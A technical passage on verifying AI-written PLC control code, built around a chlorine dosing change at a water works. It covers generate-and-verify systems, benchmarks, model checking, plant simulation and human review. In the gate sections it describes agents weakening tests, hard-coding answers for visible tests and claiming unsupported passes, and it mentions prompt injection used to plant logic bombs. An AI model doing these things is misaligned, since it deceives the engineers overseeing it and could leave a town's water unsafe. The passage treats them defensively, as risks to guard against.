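Building these checks into PLC code generation goes back to LLM4PLC. Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) ran a language model's drafts through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and returned the errors to the language model while a user guided the process. According to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this raised the pass rate from 47 to 72 percent.

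Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, removed the user from the loop and divided the work among several agents. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o, the system produced programs that passed verification for 68 percent of easy tasks and 42 percent of medium ones, in a set of only 23 tasks. *AutoPLC* (2024) focused on vendors' dialects, retrieving examples from a vendor's library and feeding back errors from the vendor's own compiler. More than 90 percent of its programs compiled, compared with 27 percent for Claude 3.5 alone in TIA Portal. It reached 78 percent in formal verification, also on 23 tasks.

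SemaPLC, the agent system that one company's engineers used on customer projects, reviews a program against the written requirement, compiles it and runs it with forced inputs. The paper *SemaPLC* compares this system with the three older systems, using seven language models and two sets of tasks.

The first set has 117 tasks that each ask for a single program or function block. A separate model checker, which the agent can't use, tests the result. SemaPLC passed 72.6 percent of the tasks on average over the seven models, ahead of Agents4PLC at 63.9, AutoPLC at 62.4 and LLM4PLC at 30.2. But a program passes if it satisfies at least 80 percent of its properties, so a dosing program with five properties could fail the one about the empty tank and still pass. That threshold may be reasonable for comparing research systems, but a plant's gate should require every property marked as essential.

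The other set has 65 tasks, each to write one section of an existing plant project. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the program's outputs match those of a hidden reference when both run under up to six scenarios. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 and AutoPLC, the next best, 31.4. SemaPLC's lead depends heavily on the model: with GPT-5.5, it scored 65.4 and Agents4PLC 63.6, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. The score also leaves out alarm and fault outputs, which would matter most in a plant.

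With one of the seven models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the study added the checks one at a time:

| Checks in use | Programs that compile (%) | Agreement with the reference (0–100) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Review against the requirement | 70.8 | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1 | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compiler and run with forced inputs | 84.6 | 54.1 | 129,000 |

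Much of the compiler's gain comes from programs that previously didn't run and so scored zero. Adding the last check raises agreement by more than 10 points, even though hardly any more programs compile, because the agent can now see wrong outputs and correct them. These gains come from one model, with the checks added in one order, so they may not carry over to another setup.

Running the program can expose errors that a compiler misses, as it did in a task from a coking refinery. The controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed. SemaPLC's draft used one fixed value for both cases, which a compiler accepts because the value is a valid number. When the agent forced the low-flow condition, the program returned 2500 instead of 500. The agent corrected the selection and ran the checks again, and both cases then gave the right value.

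Even with every check in place, 46 percent of the comparisons failed. An expected output was missing in 18 percent. Wrong values made up 7 percent in normal operation and 17 percent when a reading went beyond its limits. This difference matters when testing a plant's own programs, because abnormal readings are rare in operation and engineers may test them last.

The 45 percent cut in development time mentioned earlier comes from internal project reports at KUKA, a robot maker that has built the system into its engineering software. *SemaPLC* reports no comparison group and no count of faults found later, so the figure is evidence of faster development but doesn't measure the quality of the code.

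### Tying the evidence to the file

In SemaPLC, fixed software decides when a program is finished, and the model can't override it. Any edit to the program voids every earlier pass. The software also compares each pass that the agent reports with the log of what the tools actually did, and marks claims the log doesn't support as unchecked. Before delivery, it requires the file's hash, or fingerprint, to match that of the version that last compiled, and it requires a logged run with forced inputs. The agent gets two repair attempts for each check, and editing the file doesn't reset the count. If a required check still fails after that, the software reports the task as incomplete.

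The rule about edits is strict so that no one has to trust the agent's guess about what an edit affects. For example, changing a starting value can alter the first scan, the alarm logic and the dose. SemaPLC leaves a small gap because it runs its forced-input test on a copy with test connections added, so the tested file differs slightly from the delivered one. A plant can close the gap by repeating the test on the delivered file, and it should also confirm that no forced value is still active.

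Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC from its published code and ran it with GPT-4o on their 301 tasks. Its gate accepted 75 programs, 6 of which were wrong. It did not accept 69 correct programs, 42 of which it explicitly rejected. The rebuild used an adapter and an older model, so the rates may not apply to KUKA's version. Still, the result fits the design, since the gate guarantees that the evidence belongs to the file but not that the tests were the right ones.

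The water works can adopt the same rule without the rest of the system. The package that carries Job B into the plant already lists the file's fingerprint, and the test results can go next to it:

```
file             DosePump.scl, fingerprint 9f2c41...
compiled         yes, with the plant's compiler version
properties       2 proved, 0 violated, 1 unknown (alarm delay)
forced inputs    14 of 14 passed, every scan compared
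tests            fingerprint 41ab07...
```

A script on a computer that the agent cannot access should write these lines. The tests need their own fingerprint because an agent can also get a pass by weakening a test. The "unknown" has to stay visible so that a reviewer knows which behavior nobody has proved.

### How a verdict can mislead

Timers cause the most trouble for proofs. In a pool of 1,293 programs that SemaPLC delivered, 32 had a standard on-delay timer. The study's model checker, PLCverif with a second engine, reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of those 32 programs, mostly because it couldn't translate them. Even among programs with neither timers nor decimal numbers, it reached no verdict on 24 percent of the properties.

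A tool that supports timers can still search too few scans to reach the end of a delay. At 10 milliseconds per scan, a five-minute delay takes 30,000 scans, so a search of the first 200 covers only its first two seconds. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) also found that expected verdicts for timer programs did not carry over from one tool to another, because the tools count a timer's scans differently. For timers, a plant should rely mainly on forced-input tests with the same controller model and firmware.

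A verifier can also be wrong because it mistranslates the program. Before proving anything, it converts the PLC program into an internal form, and usually nobody has proved that this conversion preserves the program's meaning. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) built an independent version of the rules of ladder logic in *K-ESBMC* and used it to check their earlier verifier on 13 programs. The two disagreed on three, and the verifier was wrong each time.

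In one case the verifier wrongly certified a program for a stairwell light. The property required the light to be on only while the motion sensor or a button was active, but a timer keeps the light on after the person has left, and the verifier skipped that timer. The property itself looks mistaken, since such a timer is meant to keep the light on, but the verifier would also skip a timer in a program for a chlorine pump. It did print a warning about the skipped timer, so a plant's gate should treat any warning about an unsupported element as a failed check. In the other two cases, both versions of a traffic light program, the verifier let the timers take impossible values and raised a false alarm.

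The internal form may also use larger numbers than the controller does. On a small Arduino-type controller, a tank sensor reads from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies the reading by 100 before converting it to a percentage. At a reading of 898, the tank is 88 percent full and the product is 89,800. A signed 16-bit number can't exceed 32,767, so the product wraps around, the program calculates 23 percent, and the high-level alarm doesn't sound. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) showed that a verifier working with 32-bit numbers proves this alarm correct. Structured Text's ordinary `INT` type also has 16 bits, so the same error can occur on a larger PLC.

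The verifier needs realistic input ranges as well as a 16-bit setting. With the 16-bit setting alone, it reported 54 overflows across 123 real programs, all of them false, because it allowed sensor readings such as −32,764 that no sensor of this type can send. Limiting the inputs to their real range removed all 54 alarms but did not produce proofs in their place, and the verifier ended with 32 programs proved and 91 unknown. None of the 123 contained a real overflow of this kind, so the fault is probably rare in ordinary logic. Code that scales sensor readings, such as Job B, is more exposed.

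Model checking can also find hidden triggers. A logic bomb is code that stays inactive until a condition occurs, such as a particular tank level, and then does damage. An attacker might use prompt injection to make an agent write one. Ordinary tests will probably never meet the condition, but a model checker can work out the input that triggers the bomb. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) reports detecting all 30 bombs in one public collection and 149 of 150 in another, with no false alarms. On a later version of the second collection, with more complicated arithmetic, the detection rate dropped to 49 percent because the solver ran out of time.

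The search only finds bombs that hang the scan or break a stated property. Dantas and colleagues considered the obvious property for a set of sabotaged tank controllers in their benchmark, that the valves never open at the wrong moment. Checking that property would have labeled every sabotaged program safe, because the attackers' code left the valves alone and put the controller into an endless loop. A bomb that slightly raises the chlorine dose would likewise escape unless a property limits the dose.

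### Checking the checks

Bad test criteria are common even in published research. PLC engineers audited the 117 single-block tasks from the Agents4PLC project for *SemaPLC* and found defects in the test criteria of 43. They and later reviewers corrected faults that included wrong constants, contradictions and conditions that are always true, so older scores on these tasks deserve some caution.

Correct criteria can also cover too little. For *K-ESBMC*, Dantas and colleagues planted small faults in two benchmark programs, such as reversing a contact or dropping a condition. The safety properties supplied with the programs caught only 11 of the 40 faults that changed what the program did. For a second group of programs, they had written properties to check each element, and these caught 32 of 73 faults.

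A plant can do the same with its own gate before relying on it. For Job B, an engineer might plant these faults, one at a time, in a program known to be good:

| Planted fault | Check that should stop it | Why it might get through |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled signal name | Compiler | The wrong name also exists in the project |
| The block also writes to the well pump | Static rules | The list of permitted outputs is out of date |
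| The pump keeps running when its tank runs low | Model checker | Every test starts with the pump off |
| The pump never runs | Forced inputs | All the properties say what must not happen |
| The program takes liters a second for cubic meters an hour | Forced inputs | The tester made the same assumption |
| An alarm delay of 5 minutes is set to 50 | Forced inputs | The test stops before the alarm is due |

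If a fault gets through, the engineer adds the property or test that would have caught it and runs the whole set again. Some tests should stay out of the sandbox, because an agent that can read every test may write code that passes only those tests, for instance by returning 0.72 whenever the reading is 20. Testing the code on a few readings the agent hasn't seen would expose this.

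## Testing against a simulated plant and real hardware

Forced inputs don't show how the equipment will respond. Plant equipment takes time to respond to a command and sometimes doesn't respond at all, so a program can issue the right commands in the right order and still fail.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must grasp a workpiece before a lift raises it. The generated program tells the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. In Structured Text, the idea looks like this:

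```
GripperClose := Start;
Wait(IN := GripperClose, PT := T#150ms);
LiftUp := Wait.Q;
```

`Wait` is a timer whose output `Q` turns on after 150 milliseconds. In one of the tasks in their benchmark, PLCWorld, a gripper takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds to close. If it closes in 120, the lift carries the workpiece up. If it takes 180, the lift leaves 30 milliseconds too early and rises empty. The program's outputs are identical in both cases, so a test that looks only at outputs can't tell them apart. The repair is to wait for the sensor that confirms the grasp:

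```
LiftUp := GripperClose AND Holding;
```

### Closing the loop

PLCWorld connects each program to its simulated plant in three steps, which it repeats in every scan:

```
outputs, new memory  =  Exec(memory, sensor readings)
new plant state      =  F(plant state, outputs, conditions)
next sensor readings =  H(new plant state, conditions)
```

`Exec` is one scan of the program, `F` is the model of the equipment, and `H` calculates the sensor readings. The conditions are things the program doesn't control, such as how fast a particular gripper closes or when a request arrives. Each scan advances a simulated clock by one scan period, so an hour of plant time can take much less than an hour to test.

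For Job B, the change to the dosing pump, a useful plant model can be very small:

```
chlorine in the water = dose rate * solution strength / water flow
analyzer reading      = the same figure, delayed by the time in the pipe
solution left         = solution left - dose rate * elapsed time
```

In this model, the version of Job B with the unit error lowers the analyzer reading from 1 gram of chlorine per cubic meter to 0.28.

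The delay matters too. Suppose the pipe between the dosing point and the analyzer holds 3.6 cubic meters. Treated water reaches the analyzer in 3 minutes at 72 cubic meters an hour, but takes 9 minutes at 24. If the program raises an alarm when the analyzer still reads low 5 minutes after dosing starts, a correct dose will cause a false alarm at the lower flow but not at the higher one. An engineer who sets the analyzer reading by hand would probably miss this, because a forced reading doesn't depend on the flow.

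### What PLCWorld measured

PLCWorld, published by Kim and colleagues in October 2026, has 100 invented tasks that draw on control programs, drawings and manuals from real manufacturing equipment. An easy task involves one function, such as picking up a product. A medium task links several functions of one job, and a hard task has independent jobs sharing equipment or space. Each program runs unchanged under several conditions, which vary the starting state, response times and incoming requests, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs.

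The benchmark records task success and safety violations separately for each run, and a program can complete its task while still committing a violation. A task succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline and all steps happen in the required order. A safety violation is any breach of a stated rule, such as moving into a space that isn't clear.

Kim and colleagues also tested the software that judges the runs. It accepted a correct reference program for every task under all 473 pairs, as well as 72 alternative programs that solved tasks in other permitted ways. They wrote 542 faulty programs, each meant to break a particular rule, and the software detected every intended violation under at least one condition.

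Six models each wrote three programs per task, in a single reply and without tools or feedback. Adapted versions of the four generate-and-verify systems from the previous section, all using GPT-5.5, produced one program per task. For a fair comparison, the table shows one of GPT-5.5's own three runs separately.

| Method | Success, easy (%) | Success, hard (%) | Safety violations, all levels (%) | Execution Gap (%) |
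|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.5, single run | 80.2 | 27.1 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| AutoPLC | 88.7 | 25.9 | 15.6 | 40.7 |
| LLM4PLC | 81.1 | 17.1 | 19.4 | 44.3 |
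| SemaPLC | 82.1 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 45.5 |
| Agents4PLC | 78.3 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 48.8 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 percent of easy cases, 84.09 percent of medium ones and 24.51 percent of hard ones. Sharing equipment may not be the only reason for the drop, because hard tasks are also much bigger. The hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 for the easy ones.

Both success and safety fell on harder tasks. On easy tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 1.67 percent of the motion runs and none of the handling runs. On hard tasks, the rates were 65.12 percent for motion and 32.24 percent for handling. These rates exclude programs that never ran in the plant.

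The generate-and-verify systems didn't help consistently. AutoPLC succeeded in 63.0 percent of cases, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5.5's single run, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the other three scored lower. SemaPLC used about 45 times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5 alone, in a sample of 18 tasks. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that none of the adapted systems ran its drafts against a plant, so their feedback couldn't show that a workpiece had been left behind.

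More time wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. In 2,429 of the failed or unsafe cases, the program had not validly completed its task by the deadline. When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline, only 45 of those cases became successes.

### Execution Gap

Execution Gap is the share of accepted cases that go wrong in the plant:

```
Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ V)| / |A|
```

`A` is the set of cases whose program passed an earlier check, `F` is the set in which the task failed, and `V` is the set with a safety violation. A case in both `F` and `V` counts once.

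GPT-5.5's three runs add up to 1,419 cases (3 × 473). The earlier check accepted the programs behind 1,393 of them, with these results:

| | No violation seen | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

The gap includes every case except the 873, which is 16 + 289 + 215 = 520 of the 1,393 cases, or 37.33 percent.

The gap can also be low because the check rejects many cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller gap than GPT-5.5, at 30.68 percent, but the check accepted only 82 percent of its cases, compared with 98 percent for GPT-5.5. Across all assigned cases, GPT-5.5 succeeded without a violation in 62 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57 percent.

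The earlier check covered only the program's format, its declared inputs and outputs, and whether it used supported language features, so a plant's own gates should stop more. A compiler alone might not add much, though. The final AutoPLC programs that a commercial PLC compiler had accepted still went wrong in 179 of 452 cases (40 percent). Formal proof looks better. Programs whose properties Agents4PLC managed to verify succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without a violation. But these programs covered only 11 of the 100 tasks, probably some of the simpler ones, and verification ran out of time on 69.

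The scores also come from models that had only one attempt at writing the code. Stronger models released since then, or an agent that could run its draft against the plant and correct it, might do much better. The percentages are therefore a better measure of what the earlier checks miss than of what AI can do now. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, still uses PLCWorld as its example of plant simulation for PLC code.

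A more lasting limitation is that nobody has compared PLCWorld's plant models with measurements from physical equipment. The models leave out contact forces and bending, so a real gripper might drop a part that a simulated one holds. Kim and colleagues ran 1,205 of the programs on a second, independent Structured Text system and got the same success and safety results in all 5,570 shared cases. But both systems used the same plant models, so an error in those models would have affected both.

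A plant can calculate its own Execution Gap by recording how often programs that passed the compiler, the proofs and the forced-input tests then fail in simulation. If the rate stays near zero over many jobs, the earlier gates are catching most of the faults that simulation can reveal. If it's high, the engineer should look for a forced-input test that would have caught each failure sooner.

### When the program and its tests share a misreading

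In one PLCWorld task, a gripper holds a workpiece and must release it onto a receiver. According to the task description, sensor X22 confirms that the receiver has received the workpiece. The adapted Agents4PLC system treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. X22 turns on only after the gripper lets go, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions.

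The program had passed formal verification. Agents4PLC had also generated the properties for the model checker. They required X22 to be on before the gripper opened, and the program satisfied them. The model checker treated X22 as an input that could turn on at any time, and it had no model of the plant to show that X22 could never turn on before the gripper opened.

Agents4PLC had generated the properties from the task description without access to the code, but this didn't help because the same model misread the same signal twice. Chen and colleagues found a related problem in a small trial where models wrote tests without seeing any program. Of the 138 sets of tests that gave repeatable results, 63 rejected the correct reference program.

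Hiding the draft from the test writer is therefore not enough. Tests need an author other than the person or model that wrote the program. A different model is better than the same one, but two models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If the sentence about X22 is unclear, someone has to ask the technician who installed the sensor.

The same rule applies to the simulated plant. If an agent writes both Job B and its plant model, it may wrongly assume in both that the flow meter reports cubic meters per hour. The simulated analyzer then reads exactly 1, and the faulty program passes.

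This matters in practice because AI agents have started building plant models, as in *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026). *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) calls it an open question whether building and running such a model is enough to reveal an agent's mistakes.

Old measurements are a better check. The engineer can feed a day of recorded flow from the historian into the plant model, along with the old fixed pump speed, and compare the predicted chlorine with what the analyzer recorded. Suppose the old pump ran at 0.72 liters an hour and the recorded flow is 20. If the model treats this as cubic meters an hour, it predicts 3.6 grams of chlorine per cubic meter, while the analyzer recorded about 1. Water uses up some chlorine on the way, but this normally explains only small differences, not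 a factor of 3.6.

### From software controller to spare equipment

Tests become more expensive as they get closer to the real plant, so each kind should find only what the cheaper ones can't.

| Test | Cost | What it newly reveals | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software controller with forced inputs | Hours, and no hardware | Wrong arithmetic, order or timers | All tests pass, and the open questions are about how the equipment responds |
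| Simulated plant | Perhaps a day or two for a dosing pump, months for a production line | Waiting for the wrong signal, delays, machines that get in each other's way | All varied runs pass, and adding detail to the model no longer changes a result |
| Hardware in the loop | A spare controller with its input and output cards, and time to wire them | Real scan times, firmware differences, wrongly scaled signals | Selected runs match the simulation, and the longest scan is well below the watchdog limit |
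| Spare equipment | A spare pump or valve, a bench and a technician's day | What the machine really does when commanded | Measurements stay within tolerance over the whole working range |

Virtual commissioning means testing a control program against a model of the equipment before starting the real thing. Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric both sell software for it. It can catch faults that aren't visible in the code. Li and colleagues describe AI-written programs for industrial robots that passed static checks, but the vendor's simulator then showed that a suction gripper let go at the wrong height and that the arm couldn't reach some of its targets.

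*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop setup that connects real industrial PLCs to a training simulator for a nuclear power plant. The PLCs take over single functions, such as controlling the water level in a steam generator, and the simulator simulates the rest of the plant.

The test bench needs its own check before anyone relies on it. *PLCBench* (2026), a security benchmark with real controllers, has a procedure that a plant can copy:

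1. Load the program with the vendor's own software and put the controller in run mode.
2. Send a known sensor reading, and confirm that the controller's output comes back and changes the simulated plant.
3. Reset the controller's stored values, read them back to make sure, and return the simulated plant to its starting state.
4. Let everything run for the full length of a test without touching it.

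The last step is easy to skip, but if the simulated tank slowly overflows when nobody has done anything, the engineer can't tell whether a later failure comes from the new code or from the test bench.

Both setups pass the simulated readings to the controller as data, which is convenient but bypasses the input cards. For Job B, at least the flow signal should arrive over a real wire. A flow meter might send 4 milliamps for no flow and 20 milliamps for 40 liters a second, so a flow of 20 liters a second arrives as 12 milliamps. If the input card is set to 0 to 20 milliamps, the controller reads 24 liters a second and doses 20 percent too much. A test that writes "20" straight into the controller's memory can't find this error.

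The technician can use a spare dosing pump to pump plain water into a measuring cylinder. At 0.72 liters an hour, 120 milliliters should collect in 10 minutes. If only 96 milliliters collect, the real dose is 20 percent too low, even though the program, the controller and the wiring are correct. The engineer should then put the measured rate into the plant model and repeat the simulated runs.

All of this hardware should be spare, because an AI-assisted experiment by the security company Forescout permanently disabled a real PLC. If the water works already keeps a spare controller in its sandbox, it can use that one here.

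### How well simulated results carry over

Li and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on real equipment. Their figures come from robots, so are only a rough guide for a plant. In one study, AI-written programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot. In another, programs solved 10 tasks in simulation and 8 of those in reality.

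Some results carried over to real hardware much worse. In a study of robotic endoscopy, a way of combining controllers looked good on replayed data, but all 16 attempts on the physical device ended in an emergency stop. Replay is a good check on a plant model but a poor substitute for one, because recorded data, like forced inputs, doesn't change when the new program acts differently from the old one.

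The automatic check that decides whether a simulated run passes can also be wrong. An audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks found 22 bugs, and one benchmark counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin. Plant staff should watch a few simulated runs from start to finish before relying on the check.

Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, writes that the need for precise digital models limits such systems in general. For Job B, the model only needs to be precise about the unit of the flow meter, the volume of the pipe and the real output of the pump. A three-line model with those values right is more useful than a detailed 3D model with one of them wrong. Even then, only a cautious trial on the live plant can answer some questions, such as how much chlorine the water consumes on a hot day.

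### Varying the conditions for Job B

One successful run shows that the program works when everything responds as expected. PLCWorld's conditions vary timing, starting states and requests, and a plant should add sensor faults. *SemaPLC* describes two simple ways to generate them: push a measured value beyond its normal limits, and flip the on-off inputs. For Job B, the tests might include these:

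| Kind of change | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Water flows at 24 cubic meters an hour, so it takes 9 minutes to reach the analyzer | No false alarm for low chlorine |
| Timing | The water stops within a second instead of slowing down gradually | Dosing stops too, so no chlorine builds up in standing water |
| Sensor fault | The flow reading sticks at 20 after the water has stopped | Dosing stops and an alarm sounds |
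| Sensor fault | The flow reading drops to zero while water is still flowing | An alarm sounds before untreated water reaches the town |
| Sensor fault | `TankLow` stays off while the solution tank empties | An alarm sounds once the analyzer reading falls |
| Starting state | Power returns while water is flowing and the solution tank is low | The dosing pump stays off |
| Starting state | The engineer loads the new version at 4 p.m., with most of the day's chlorine limit used | The running total carries over |

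The independent author should write down the correct results before the first run. Some of them depend on decisions about the plant more than about the code. For example, if the flow meter fails, the water works has to choose between dosing at a fixed rate and shutting off the supply, and a programmer or a model shouldn't make that choice alone.

The stuck flow meter shows why the plant model has to include how signals are connected. In a forced-input test, an engineer would set the flow reading to 20 and `WaterFlowing` to off, and the pump would stop correctly. But if the real plant derives `WaterFlowing` from the same flow meter, a stuck meter also keeps `WaterFlowing` on, and the pump continues injecting chlorine after the water stops. A plant model that follows the wiring drawing reproduces this failure. Fixing it requires a separate flow switch, because changing the program can't provide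 an independent flow signal.

Testing every combination of four flow rates, three response times, five sensor conditions (including healthy ones) and four starting states takes 240 runs. If each run covers an hour of operation, a real controller needs 10 days to complete them, because it can't run faster than real time. A simulation that runs 60 times faster finishes in 4 hours. The full set should therefore run in simulation, and the hardware bench should repeat perhaps a dozen runs, mainly those that came closest to failing.

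The test values should include both ends of each permitted range, since the gripper program works at 120 milliseconds and fails at 180. Even the deliberately faulty programs in PLCWorld passed in 16 of their 739 runs, because the conditions in those runs didn't expose the fault.

A run should also continue after the program seems to have succeeded. When Kim and colleagues extended their deadlines, GPT-4o's programs went from succeeding to failing in 11 cases because they didn't hold the finished state for the longer period. For Job B, at least one run should continue past midnight, when the program resets the day's chlorine total.

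## Human review and approval

After Job B, the change to the dosing pump, has passed the automatic checks and the tests in the simulated plant, people still have to decide whether it should control the real pump. That decision involves questions no test can settle, such as how much chlorine the town's water should contain. Reviewers may also catch faults that the tests missed, but only if they have the right documents and enough time. An engineer who gets only a long program export and an "approve" button can do little except trust the author.

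### The review package

A useful package starts with a single page, with the detailed files attached. For Job B it might look like this:

```
requirement   1 g of chlorine per cubic meter at flows of 5 to 40 L/s
              dosing stops when the flow stops
difference    DosePump: one formula replaced, two alarms added
              compared with the program read back from PLC-2 today
evidence      14 forced-input tests, 240 simulated runs, 12 bench runs
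known gaps    alarm delay not proved
              chlorine loss on hot days not measured
way back      previous version 77d0e1..., loaded by the duty engineer
written by    AI agent, prompted by M. Patel
```

A person should write the requirement from the plant's documents before the agent starts. Armenta advises engineers to give an AI tool the operating sequence, the alarms and the failure conditions, and the same text can serve as the requirement. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) watched 32 software practitioners review code, and 14 of them used the prompt printed above it as background or as the requirement to check against. The prompt alone is a poor substitute for a separate requirement. If the prompt for Job B gave the wrong unit for the flow meter, the code would match the prompt and still be wrong.

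Reviewers have to see the proposed code compared with the program in the controller, not with the project file, because someone may have changed the controller without updating the file. A tool should produce this comparison, and reviewers should not rely on the agent's summary of its own work.

Authors are tempted to leave the "known gaps" entry empty. Every test campaign leaves something untested, so reviewers have good reason to send back a package that lists no gaps.

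### Who reviews, and what they answer

| Reviewer | Main question | For Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Control engineer | Does the code meet the requirement, including after a restart or a failed signal? | What happens to the day's chlorine total when the new version loads? |
| Process engineer | Is the requirement right for the process? | How many liters an hour should the pump inject at 5 and at 40 liters a second? |
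| Operator | Can the people on shift see what the program is doing and take over? | Which alarm sounds if the flow meter sticks, and what do you do next? |
| Security | What can the change reach, and who could alter it on the way? | Does the block open a connection, and does the agent have any account on the workstation? |

Most of the questions about Job B need a number or an action as an answer, because anyone can say yes to "Is the formula correct?" without checking it. The process engineer should work out the two doses by hand before seeing any test results. The correct doses are 0.18 and 1.44 liters an hour, while the version with the unit error gives 0.05 and 0.4.

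At a small water works, one person may have to fill two of these roles, which is workable as long as the person who prompted the agent doesn't also approve the result. Tests need an independent author for the same reason. If nobody else on the staff can read Structured Text, the plant needs a contractor or an engineer from a neighboring utility.

CISA recommends settling responsibilities in advance, including those of AI vendors, so that nobody disputes them after an incident. Its guidance leaves final responsibility for functional safety with people.

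### Management of change

Process plants already have a procedure for such decisions, called management of change. Someone proposes a change in writing, specialists assess it, a named person approves it, and the plant updates its drawings and instructions. The procedure is meant to prevent accidents like the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. Staff had bypassed a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed.

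The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires plants that hold large amounts of listed hazardous chemicals to follow a procedure called management of change. Before a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. It must also train the affected staff before start-up. A plant that doses a weak chlorine solution may well fall outside this rule, but the five items to consider before a change make a good form for Job B.

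For an AI-written change, this procedure should begin with a ticket that states one purpose, written before the agent starts work. A ticket written afterward tends to describe whatever the agent produced. If the agent also fixes other problems it notices along the way, each fix needs its own ticket.

A plant should treat rewritten logic as a change, even when its behavior is supposed to stay the same. The OSHA rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for an identical one. An engineer might claim this exemption after asking an agent to tidy up an old block or translate it from ladder logic into Structured Text. But a large rewrite of ordinary software suggests that behavior can change unintentionally. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The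 translation introduced 19 known regressions, most of them from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

### Comparing ladder programs

Structured Text is easy to compare, because a standard tool can mark each changed line. Ladder logic is a drawing. Suppose the well pump has start and stop buttons, and an agent changes the first version below into the second:

```
before   --+--[ Start ]--+--[/ Stop ]--( Pump )
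           |             |
           +--[ Pump  ]--+

after    --+--[ Start ]--------------+--( Pump )
           |                         |
           +--[ Pump  ]--[/ Stop ]---+
```

Power flows from left to right, and `[/ Stop ]` lets it through only while nobody is pressing the stop button. Both versions contain the same four elements, and in ordinary use both start and stop the pump. But if the start button sticks, the stop button no longer works in the second version.

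A reviewer could easily miss where one vertical line ends. Exporting the drawings as text may not help, because the export can contain position and identification numbers for every element. Adding one contact near the top may renumber everything below it, so the comparison tool marks hundreds of lines as changed even though their meaning is the same.

Many vendors' engineering tools can show two ladder versions side by side, and that is the place to start. The engineer can also write out each changed rung as a formula:

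```
before   Pump := (Start OR Pump) AND NOT Stop;
after    Pump := Start OR (Pump AND NOT Stop);
```

A solver of the kind used in model checking can then search for inputs that make the two versions behave differently. Here it finds only one case, with both buttons pressed, so the reviewer only has to decide whether that behavior is right for the plant. If the agent was supposed to tidy up the code without changing its behavior, any difference means it made a mistake.

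### How well people find faults

None of the experiments below reports PLC engineers among its participants, so the numbers apply only loosely to a plant.

Complicated code leads reviewers to accept more mistakes. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants were asked to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Those who saw complex code accepted wrong revisions significantly more often. Whether they were told that an AI or a person had written the revision made no statistically supported difference.

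Labels may still affect how people read code. Khojah and colleagues labeled some passages of human-written code as AI-generated. The practitioners, who had up to 10 minutes for each file of about 77 lines, looked at labeled passages for up to 60 percent longer when the code was complex. Their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading, and the experiment didn't measure whether they found the planted faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which people who knew that code came from an AI searched and verified more, but had a higher mental workload. Labels are easy to add and help later investigations, but a plant shouldn't count them as a check.

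*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an online experiment in which comments in AI-written code influenced how much of it 173 programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. A comment such as `// flow in cubic meters per hour` could convince a reviewer of Job B even if it were false. Reviewers can guard against this by hiding the comments on a first reading.

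*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) studied 917 students working with AI-written code that sometimes contained small planted bugs, such as a changed operator. About 90 percent of the 2,636 sessions ended in success, but a session could include several attempts, so this is not the rate at which students detected bugs. The students also had a defined exercise to solve, whereas a plant engineer may have to find out what the code should do.

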